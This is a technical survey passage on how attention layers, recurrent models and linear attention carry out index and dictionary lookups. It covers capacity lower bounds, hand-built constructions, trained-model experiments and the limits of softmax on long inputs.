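Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky originally proved their lower bound for this task. Their input alternates between Bob's symbols and Alice's bits. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the input ends with another question mark. An induction head must then output the bit he wants, so Alice's message has to contain all of her bits. Even with only three symbols, one layer needs $hdp$ to grow in proportion to the input length $n$. For two layers, a constant number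 of heads and coordinates is enough, with $O(\log n)$ bits each.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers also suffice for induction heads that match the last $k$ symbols, for any $k$. Earlier constructions with one head per layer used three layers. Training can also find the two-layer solution. In experiments in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), induction heads formed in the second layer just as the loss suddenly dropped.

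### Models with a fixed-size memory

A transformer keeps a key and a value vector for every position it has read, so its memory grows with the input. A *recurrent* model instead reads one symbol at a time and updates a hidden state of fixed size. Suppose this state consists of $S$ numbers of $p$ bits each. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a recurrent model can do index lookup on every sequence of length $N$ only if

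$$S \ge \frac{N}{p}.$$

The proof uses a standard problem called INDEX. Alice has a string of $N$ bits and Bob has a position $i$. She sends him one message, and he must name her $i$-th bit. Since $i$ could be any position, her message has to distinguish all $2^N$ strings, which takes $N$ bits.

Alice and Bob could use a recurrent model to solve this problem. Alice feeds it her bits and sends Bob the hidden state, which takes $Sp$ bits. Bob then feeds it the position $i$ and reads off the answer, so $Sp$ must be at least $N$. The same bound holds for dictionary lookup, where Alice feeds the model a list of keys that she and Bob agreed on beforehand, with her bits as the values.

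The proof makes no assumption about how the model updates its state, so it applies to any update rule. Allowing mistakes does not help much, because INDEX still needs a number of bits proportional to $N$ if Bob only has to be right two thirds of the time.

The bound is small at practical sizes. Storing 1,000 one-bit values in 16-bit numbers requires a state of at least 63 numbers. If each value can be any of 1,000 tokens, the bound rises to 9,966 bits, or 623 numbers. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that a state of 128 numbers with 64 bits each meets the bound for tables of up to about 8,000 entries.

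The question's position at the end also matters. If the requested key came before the table, the model could store that key, compare it with each entry and keep only the matching value.

On some tasks, though, a model with fixed-size memory can be smaller than a one-layer transformer. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that a recurrent model of constant size can check whether two types of brackets match when they are nested at most two deep, while a one-layer transformer must grow almost linearly with the length of the string.

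### Linear attention

Linear attention sits between the two designs. It has queries, keys and values but leaves out the exponential and, in its simplest form, the division by the sum of the weights:

$$o = \sum_j (q \cdot k_j)\, v_j = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big)\, q.$$

The sum in brackets is a single matrix, and each new entry adds $v_j k_j^\top$ to it. With $m$ coordinates per key and $d_v$ per value, the matrix has $m d_v$ numbers however long the table is. Linear attention is therefore a recurrent model with $S = m d_v$, and the bound from INDEX applies to it.

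To see how a lookup goes wrong, let the query equal the wanted key $k_*$. As Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, point out, the output splits into a signal and interference:

$$o = (k_* \cdot k_*)\, v_* + \sum_{j \neq *} (k_j \cdot k_*)\, v_j.$$

With one-hot keys, the interference is zero. Linear attention then returns exactly 2 for the small table, whereas softmax with a gap of 1 returned 4.62. A missing key returns 0, so the table doesn't need a null key. However, if c occurs twice, with values 2 and 8, the layer returns their sum, 10.

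Nearly orthogonal keys work much less well. Take the 1,000 sign vectors with 443 coordinates, and give each a random value vector of length 1. The squared overlap of two keys is 1/443 on average, so the interference has a typical length of

$$\sqrt{\frac{999}{443}} \approx 1.5,$$

while the signal has length 1. Softmax with a multiplier of 10 reduces the interference to about 0.2% of the signal. A wrong key with an overlap of ¼ gets a quarter of the match's weight in linear attention, but only $e^{-7.5}$, or 0.06%, of it under softmax. Multiplying the queries by 10 does nothing for linear attention, because the signal and the interference grow by the same factor.

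Zhong and colleagues calculate the ratio of squared interference to squared signal for random Gaussian keys. For linear attention, the ratio is about $n/m$, which is 15.6 for 1,000 entries and 64 coordinates. When the scores are divided by $\sqrt{m}$, as usual, and then exponentiated, their formula gives about 0.0008 for the same sizes.

Better keys would not help much. The eigenvalue argument that limited the number of nearly orthogonal vectors also shows that the squared overlaps between one key and all the others add up to at least $N/m - 1$ on average. With random values and a full table, the interference is therefore larger than the signal once $N$ exceeds $2m$, whichever keys we choose. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) derives the same limit and raises it to the order of $m^2$ entries by squaring the overlaps. This requires a larger memory, because the key vectors that produce squared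 overlaps have $m(m+1)/2$ coordinates.

However, a model often only needs to recognise which token the output resembles most. Suppose the values in the example are 1,000 different sign vectors, also with 443 coordinates. The output's dot product with the correct value is about 1, and its dot product with any other value rarely exceeds 0.4, because the interference points in no particular direction. The correct token is therefore easy to identify, even though the interference is longer than the signal.

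By this measure, capacity depends on the size of the whole matrix, not just the key dimension. However, *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) shows that if the number of entries stays a constant fraction of $d^2$ as $d$ grows, no $d \times d$ matrix can rank the right value first for every key, even if we choose the matrix freely to suit the table.

In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured how much of this capacity models can reach through training. They trained small linear-attention models on lookup tasks with 4,096 possible keys and 4,096 possible values, and the models retrieved about $S/32$ entries. With $S$ fixed, changing the number of heads or parameters made little difference. Each value carries 12 bits, so the memory held only about 0.4 bits of the table per number, far less than the INDEX bound allows.

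They then trained a single layer, as large as one in their language models, on tables of 4,096 entries. Its memory held roughly 130,000 numbers, and it retrieved 3,018 of the entries. A variant called DeltaNet retrieved 3,442. Before storing a new value, DeltaNet subtracts some or all of what the memory currently returns for that key, so it can replace the old value for c instead of adding to it.

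Yet linear-attention language models are noticeably worse than softmax models at repeating rare phrases from far back in a text. Lindqvist and Orvieto closed this gap with a softmax model trained the standard way by changing only the last fifth of the linear-attention models' training. They repeated sentences within the context and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from a long context. So at these sizes, the gap seems to be due more to training than to too little memory.

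### Queries that match no key exactly

A query may also resemble a key without equalling it. In the nearest-neighbour task of Bhattamishra and colleagues, the input alternates between vectors of length 1 and their labels, and ends with a new vector. The correct output is the label of the earlier vector closest to the new one. They assume that the nearest vector's dot product with the query exceeds all others by at least $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ shrinks no faster than a power of $1/N$.

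Their two-layer solution finds the key first and then goes to the value, whereas the solution of Hampe and colleagues first brings each key and value together. Every vector's position also stores the address of the next position, which holds that vector's label. These addresses are nearly orthogonal sign vectors.

1. The first layer compares the query with all earlier vectors. Extra coordinates add 3 to the scores of vectors and subtract 6 from those of labels, and another term subtracts about 10 from the query's score with itself. The nearest vector then leads by at least $\tfrac{4}{5}\gamma$.
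2. Multiplying the scores by $\frac{5}{4\gamma}\ln(18N)$ gives the nearest vector at least 90% of the weight. For $N = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the multiplier is about 122.
3. The layer returns the address of the label with some error. Its entries should be 2 or −2, and the error leaves them at least 1.6 in size with the right sign. The feedforward network clips them to 1 or −1, which recovers the address exactly.
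4. The second layer does an index lookup with this address and returns the label.

The width and the number of bits grow only with $\log N$ if the vectors have $O(\log N)$ coordinates. A recurrent model needs a state of at least $N/(2p)$ numbers for the same task.

This construction's dot products use every coordinate of the vectors. Most transformers cannot do this within a single head, because they divide an embedding of dimension $d$ among $d/m$ heads, each with keys of only $m$ coordinates. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2025) call $m$ the *rank* of a head and ask in *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* whether many low-rank heads can replace one full-rank head.

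In their version of the task, the layer returns the nearest vector itself, so the key and value are at the same position. A single head with $m = d$ and all its matrices set to the identity does this for any number of vectors. Because all the vectors have length 1, hard attention returns the nearest one exactly, and softmax attention gets arbitrarily close to it if the scores are scaled up enough.

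Heads of lower rank have trouble even with two vectors. Amsel and colleagues draw two orthogonal vectors and a query at random, and prove that an average squared error below about $1/d$ requires more than

$$C \cdot 2^{\,d - (m+1)\log_2(2d/m)}$$

heads, for some constant $C$ and $m \le d - 3$. For $d = 64$, the power of two is about 268 million at $m = 8$ and 8,192 at $m = 16$. At $m = 32$ it is below 1, so the formula says nothing useful about heads of half the full rank. If a larger error $\epsilon$ is acceptable and $d$ is large, the necessary number of heads grows only as a power of $d/m$, but the exponent is proportional to $1/\epsilon$. These results don't depend on softmax or on limited precision. They hold for any rule that computes the weights from the query and an $m$-dimensional projection of the vectors.

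A million keys fit into 885 coordinates in the earlier result because those keys are far apart and the query is one of them, so the right key has the largest dot product by a wide margin. Here the query can point in any direction. Its dot products with the two vectors typically differ by only about $\sqrt{2/d}$, or 0.18 for $d = 64$, and often by much less. Compressing the vectors to a few coordinates changes the dot products by more than that.

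A second layer can compensate, at least for two vectors. A random head with $m = 1$ picks the nearer vector slightly more than half the time, so if there are many such heads, a majority will usually pick the right one. Amsel and colleagues use the second layer to count the votes, after adding labels to the vectors to tell them apart. Their construction uses on the order of $d^3/\epsilon^2$ heads, which for $d = 64$ means at least 262,144 times a constant. They conjecture that no transformer of fixed size with $m < d$ can do the task for every number of vectors, whatever its depth.

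In experiments that support this result, they trained transformers to find the farthest of 16 random vectors with 64 coordinates. They didn't use the nearest vector because each vector is nearest to itself. With one layer, only full-rank heads learned the task accurately, and even 128 heads of rank 32 failed. Adding layers reduced the difference but didn't remove it. The full-rank heads in one-layer models learned almost exactly the hand-built solution, with a minus sign because the task was to find the farthest vector, and a scale of over 1,000 that made softmax behave like hard attention.

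## Do trained transformers carry out such lookups?

The full-rank heads that Amsel and colleagues trained learned a scale of over 1,000 to imitate hard attention. Lookups with very short keys need a far larger scale. Hampe and colleagues tested their circle construction under softmax, without training, on random dictionaries of 100 entries from 1,000 possible keys. They measured how often the model returned the right value as they lowered the temperature, using one, two, four and eight frequencies (embedding dimensions of 4, 8, 16 and 32). Every model reached 100% accuracy at a low enough temperature, and those with more frequencies did so at temperatures closer to 1.

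The score gaps give a rough estimate of those temperatures. With one frequency, the 1,000 possible values also lie 0.36° apart on a circle, so the model returns a neighbouring value if the output turns by more than 0.18°. Suppose the table contains a key right next to the target. Its value turns the output most when it lies at a right angle to the correct value, and the wrong key's weight must then stay below about 1/320 of the matching key's. With a score gap of 0.00001, this requires a temperature of about 0.0000017, which multiplies the scores by almost 600,000. With two frequencies, the gap is 0.0077 and the values are also farther apart, so the same reasoning gives a temperature of about 0.003, or a multiplier of about 340.

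Binary keys avoid this problem. One of the Turing machines that Bates compiled into a transformer checks whether parentheses balance. It has six states and five tape symbols, and the transformer uses vectors of 59 numbers. The transformer's attention scores count matching bits, so the library's multiplier of 9,999 is more than large enough.

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), published by the AI company Percepta in March 2026, describes a larger demonstration, a transformer whose weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that C programs can compile to. The transformer has seven layers and 36 coordinates divided among 18 heads, so each head has two-dimensional keys. It writes out each step of the program as tokens and reads the program's memory by looking back at earlier tokens. Each memory read is an index lookup using the quadratic code, with key $(2j,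 -j^2)$ and query $(i, 1)$. Tzamos reports runs of millions of steps at more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, including a correct solution to a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

The lookup is fast because all the keys lie on a parabola. Along it, the score for a query rises to a single peak and then falls, so a search can halve the range at each step and find the best of a million keys in about 20 steps. For two-dimensional keys in general, the program keeps track of the convex hull, the outline around all the keys, because the highest score is always at one of its corners.

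This demonstrates hard attention, however. Tzamos says that the construction gives all the weight to the highest score and splits it equally in a tie, but the article also shows the model as a standard PyTorch transformer, whose attention module applies softmax. With the usual division by $\sqrt{2}$, softmax on the article's keys and queries would give the right position only about 47% of the weight. Exact reads therefore need either queries of much larger magnitude or a separate routine that picks the maximum. The keys also don't record when a value was written, so the head would return the average of everything ever stored at an address. To read the latest value, as intended, it also needs a tie-breaking term.

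### Training a one-layer lookup

Hampe and colleagues also trained models with one single-head attention layer on dictionary lookup. They ran each setting with five random seeds, using up to 10,000 batches of 256 random dictionaries per run. Some models started from random weights, and others from the hand-built embeddings and matrices.

When each key shared a position with its value, models trained at dimensions 16 and 32 exceeded 99% accuracy on 100 entries from 1,000 keys, whether they started from hand-built or random weights. At dimension 8, models that started from the hand-built weights reached 99.86%, while those that started from random weights performed poorly. At dimension 4, where the hand-built solution is exact under hard attention, every trained model stayed near chance. Even those that started from that solution averaged only 1.84%. A model that ignored the keys and always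 output the most common value in the table would be right about 2.1% of the time.

The tiny score gap probably explains the failure at dimension 4. Adam, the optimizer in these runs, usually changes a weight by no more than the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 10,000 steps, a weight can move by about 10. A score is the product of the target's embedding, $W^Q$, $W^K$ and the key's embedding, all of which training can enlarge. If all four became 11 times as large, the scores would grow by a factor of about 15,000, far below the roughly 600,000 needed with one frequency. With two frequencies, the scores need to grow by a factor of only about 340, which happens if each of the four becomes 4.3 times as large.

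At dimension 4, the models with a hand-built initialisation already had the right arrangement of keys, but probably couldn't produce scores large enough to use it. At dimension 8, a solution was possible, but training from random initialisation often failed to find it.

The results were much worse when keys and values occupied consecutive positions. With ten entries from 20 possible keys, accuracy rose from 13.6% at dimension 4 to 21.7% at the largest dimension. With 100 entries from 1,000 keys, it never exceeded 0.6%.

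Even the best models, at 21.7%, do not seem to have looked anything up. If we draw ten values at random from 20, the most common one occurs 2.18 times on average, so a model that always names it will be right 21.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as these models were. They had probably learned which values were in the table and how often each one occurred, but not which key each value belonged to. On the larger dictionaries, they didn't learn even that much.

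Hampe and colleagues consider these failures consistent with their lower bound for one-layer transformers. But for ten entries from 20 keys, the bound requires $hdp$ to be only about 14, and a model with one head, four coordinates and 32-bit numbers has $hdp = 128$, so the bound doesn't explain why the models failed on small dictionaries. Two other possible explanations are that the feedforward networks were too small, since they had only as many hidden units as the embedding had coordinates, or that training could not find a solution.

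### What the learned keys look like

To test whether training also produces keys on a circle, Hampe and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the learned embeddings, which measures how strongly the coordinates oscillate at each frequency across the tokens in numerical order. Models that started from the hand-built embeddings kept their original frequencies. Randomly initialised models of dimensions 8 and 16 developed a single clear peak, at frequency 1, while those of dimension 32 had no frequency that stood out.

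The peak at frequency 1 suggests that the keys lie on a single circle, but such an arrangement is hard to explain. The dictionaries are random, so renumbering the tokens would leave the task unchanged. Training should therefore not favour placing token 1 next to token 2, unless the initialisation or the data depends on the numbering. Keys on a single circle would also have a tiny gap, so the models of dimension 16 must rely on something else as well to reach their high accuracy. Hampe and colleagues conclude that training does not favour codes with several frequencies, and leave open which codes it does favour.

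There is a clearer result when the key vectors are given and the model only has to learn how to compare them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, studied a version of sparse averaging in which the model returns the average of the tokens at $q$ requested positions. Each position has a random-sign code, and the codes are nearly orthogonal to one another. The model is also given the query, a combination of codes corrected so that it scores exactly 1 against every requested position.

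Wang and colleagues merged the query and key matrices into one matrix $W$ and started both $W$ and the value matrix $V$ at zero. They proved that gradient descent then leads to

$$W = C\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix}, \qquad V = a\begin{bmatrix} I & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

where the first block of each vector holds the token and the second holds the position code. The model learns to compare position codes by their dot product and to copy the token, just as a theorist would set the weights by hand. The multiplier $C$ keeps growing and $a$ approaches 1. The theorem assumes at least two requested positions and training on the average over all possible inputs. It also assumes new random codes for every calculation, drawn until they satisfy the restricted isometry and orthogonality property.

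With one-hot codes and $T$ positions, each requested position gets a weight of

$$\frac{1}{q + (T-q)e^{-C}},$$

so attention approaches average-hard attention as $C$ grows. But it does so slowly. In their experiment, the training loss fell roughly in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. For small errors, the loss is proportional to the square of the leaked weight, which is itself proportional to $e^{-C}$. It follows that $C$ grows only as $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln t$. Raising $C$ by 1 takes about seven times as much training.

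Wang and colleagues trained the model on sequences of 200 positions, with three requested positions and 170 coordinates for the position codes, and tested it on sequences of 250 to 400 positions. The error on the longer sequences also approached zero after about 10,000 steps when they drew new codes at every training step, but it stayed above a positive constant when they used one fixed set of codes. A model trained with fixed codes can presumably adapt $W$ to the particular overlaps among those 200 codes, which does not help with the codes of new positions. When the codes change at every step, the model can only learn the general rule of comparing codes by their dot product.

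Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent models on index lookup, nearest neighbour and their other tasks. They report that the differences in performance matched their theoretical predictions.

### Attention that counts matches

A trained head can also compare keys without retrieving a value. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer models to report how often each symbol occurs in its sequence. For A, B, D, D, B, B the correct output is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. This resembles a lookup with repeated keys, except that the answer is the number of matches.

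Softmax makes such counting difficult because the weights always add up to 1. If three matching tokens share all the weight, the result is the same as for one match. An extra token at the start of the sequence solves this by taking some of the weight. If it has the same attention score as $c$ matching tokens and no other token gets any weight, it receives $1/(c+1)$, and the feedforward network can compute the count from that weight.

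In the experiments, sequences had ten symbols from an alphabet of 32. With the extra token and an embedding dimension of at least 32, models came close to 100% accuracy with one or two hidden units in the feedforward network. One model with an embedding dimension of 45 and two hidden units reached 99.9%. Without the extra token, softmax models did well only when both the embedding dimension and the number of hidden units exceeded the size of the alphabet. In those models, the feedforward network seems to have handled each symbol separately.

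Unlike the hand-built mechanism, the one in the 99.9% model gave low weights to matching tokens and high weights to non-matching ones. The weight of the extra token still depended on the count, because replacing a non-matching token with a matching one lowers the total that the extra token competes with. A search for heads that attend to matching tokens would have missed this one, although it compares tokens by their dot products, as a lookup does.

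Behrens and colleagues also trained models whose embeddings had fewer coordinates than there were symbols, so the embeddings could not all be orthogonal. Softmax and the extra token made these models more robust. As in a lookup with nearly orthogonal keys, the exponential suppresses small overlaps. Counts are also whole numbers, so a small error need not change the answer.

### Longer inputs

A lookup that works at the lengths used in training can still fail on longer inputs. An early example is the flip-flop task in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023). The input is a series of instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or read. At each "read", the model must output the most recently written bit. This only requires looking up the latest match for a single key, yet trained transformers made occasional errors.

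One possible cause is that attention weight leaks to other positions. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* proves that if the scores stay within a fixed range, no position can keep most of the weight on a long enough input. With scores between −5 and 5, one position can get at most 96% of the weight when there are 1,000 positions and 2.2% when there are a million.

Leaked attention weight does not always change the answer, though. The value matrix can map every "ignore" instruction to zero, so extra ones only shrink the output, and layer normalisation can restore its size. Extra "write" instructions do more harm because they carry their own bits, some of them wrong. The risk of error therefore depends on how many entries with other values share the weight, and a longer input does not necessarily contain more of them.

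*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), a retitled version of the paper on finding the largest item in a set, proves that a transformer's attention scores stay within a fixed range if its inputs come from a finite vocabulary. So as the input length $n$ grows, every attention weight in heads that attend to the whole input shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. This does not apply to heads that attend only to a fixed-size window.

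The model in the paper's experiment was trained on sets of at most 16 items. To give one of 16 items 99% of the weight when the others tie, a head needs a gap of 7.3 between that item's score and the others'. The same gap would give the top item 27% of the weight among 4,096 items and 2.2% among 65,536. A head that learns a gap just large enough for its training data will therefore give the top item much less weight on much longer inputs.

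*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) applies the same argument to language models with long contexts. It says that for one token to get half the weight among $N$, its score must exceed the average of the others by about $\ln N$. This lead is enough only if the other scores are nearly equal. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the average of their exponentials is $e^{s^2/2}$ times the exponential of their average, so the lead must be about $\ln N + s^2/2$. For 100,000 tokens and $s = 2$, that is 13.5 instead of 11.5.

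Other failures on long inputs occur because the network gives its top score to the wrong item. This happened often in the network that *Attention at Absolute Zero* replicated, which had to find the class of the item with the highest priority. An item's score depended mainly on its priority but also included a small offset for its class. In sets of 16, two priorities are seldom close enough for these offsets to matter, so training never removed them. Among 4,096 items, the priorities are about 256 times closer together, and the offsets often determine which item scores highest.

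### Adjusting the temperature to the length

If the right entry scores highest, lowering the temperature as the input grows can keep the attention weight on it. *Attention at Absolute Zero* tested this on tables of cards in which pairs of cards compete for attention. A temperature tuned on tables of eight cards failed at 48 cards and above, and one tuned on 32 cards failed at 256 and above. The answers were correct at every size tested, up to 364 cards, when the temperature fell as the logarithm of the number of competing pairs rose.

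Scalable-Softmax, which Nakanishi proposed in 2025, builds this adjustment into attention. It replaces $e^{s_j}$ in the softmax formula with $n^{a s_j}$, where $n$ is the length of the input and $a$ is a number that each head learns. Since $n^{a s_j} = e^{(a \ln n)s_j}$, this is ordinary softmax with the scores multiplied by $a \ln n$. If a single match leads by at least $\gamma$, its weight is at least

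$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,n^{-a\gamma}}.$$

If $a\gamma$ is above 1, the guaranteed weight approaches 1 as the input grows. With $a\gamma = 1.5$, for example, it rises from 91% at 100 entries to 99% at 10,000. If $a\gamma$ is 1, the guaranteed weight stays at about one half, and below 1 it falls towards 0. A head therefore still has to learn a large enough gap, but it no longer needs a different gap for every length. This helps less if $\gamma$ itself shrinks as the input grows, as it does for tie-breaking terms such as $j/n$.

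Entmax can avoid spreading its weight without any adjustment, because it gives a weight of exactly 0 to every entry that scores below a threshold. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) points out that adding an entry to softmax always takes some weight from the others, whereas entmax can produce exactly the same weights for inputs of very different lengths. This requires all the added entries to score below the threshold. If many of them score close to the match, entmax also divides the weight among them.

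*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* compares softmax and entmax by entropy, which measures how evenly the weight is spread. When scores stay in a fixed range, the entropy of softmax over $n$ entries grows as $\log n$, the same rate as for equal weights. The entropy of entmax is at most $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of entries with a positive weight.

### Does hard attention describe trained transformers?

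Merrill and colleagues argued in 2021 that training pushes transformers towards hard attention. Weights tend to grow during training, and larger query and key matrices have the same effect as a lower temperature. If the weights kept growing without changing direction, softmax attention would approach average-hard attention. On this view, theorems about hard attention roughly describe the behaviour that transformers approach as they train.

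Two of the trained models above fit this account. The full-rank heads of Amsel and colleagues learned a large scale, and the multiplier $C$ of Wang and colleagues grows for as long as training continues. The account is also compatible with the results on longer inputs, where attention moves towards equal weights. Merrill and colleagues consider inputs of a given length while the model's parameters grow, whereas the proofs that softmax spreads out consider a trained model with fixed parameters while the input grows. A single head can therefore become sharper throughout training and still lose its focus on a long enough input.

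Wang and colleagues' model shows both effects. With one-hot codes and 200 positions, three of them requested, $C = 8.8$ gives the requested positions a combined 99% of the attention weight. If training stops at that value of $C$, their share falls to about half at 20,000 positions. The paper's bound on the error for longer inputs grows with the square of the input length.

Whether hard attention approximates a lookup well therefore depends on the number of entries and the gap the head has learned. The table below shows how many entries the head can handle at each gap if all the wrong entries have the same score.

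| Score gap | Match keeps 99% up to | Match keeps 50% up to |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 entries | 149 entries |
| 10 | 223 entries | 22,027 entries |
| 15 | 33,000 entries | 3.3 million entries |
| 20 | 4.9 million entries | 485 million entries |

Each additional 2.3 in the gap allows about ten times as many entries, so a fairly small increase in the scores can make hard attention a good description at every length the model is used on. Hard attention is a much worse description when the gap is small. At dimension 4, the hand-built weights would perform dictionary lookup perfectly under hard attention, but the trained softmax models did no better than guessing. Hard attention also cannot describe the counting model of Behrens and colleagues, because that model reads its answer from the exact size of an attention weight.

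In a large language model, the number of entries that compete may be much smaller than the number the model could retrieve. Choraria and colleagues compared their memory model with the language model Llama-3-8B during in-context learning and factual recall. They found that the context first narrows the set of relevant memories, and the query then picks one from this set. If the context reduced 100,000 candidates to 100, the gap needed for a 99% weight would fall from 16.1 to 9.2. Their comparison includes facts stored in the model's weights, so it is only indirect evidence about lookups in a table the model has just read.
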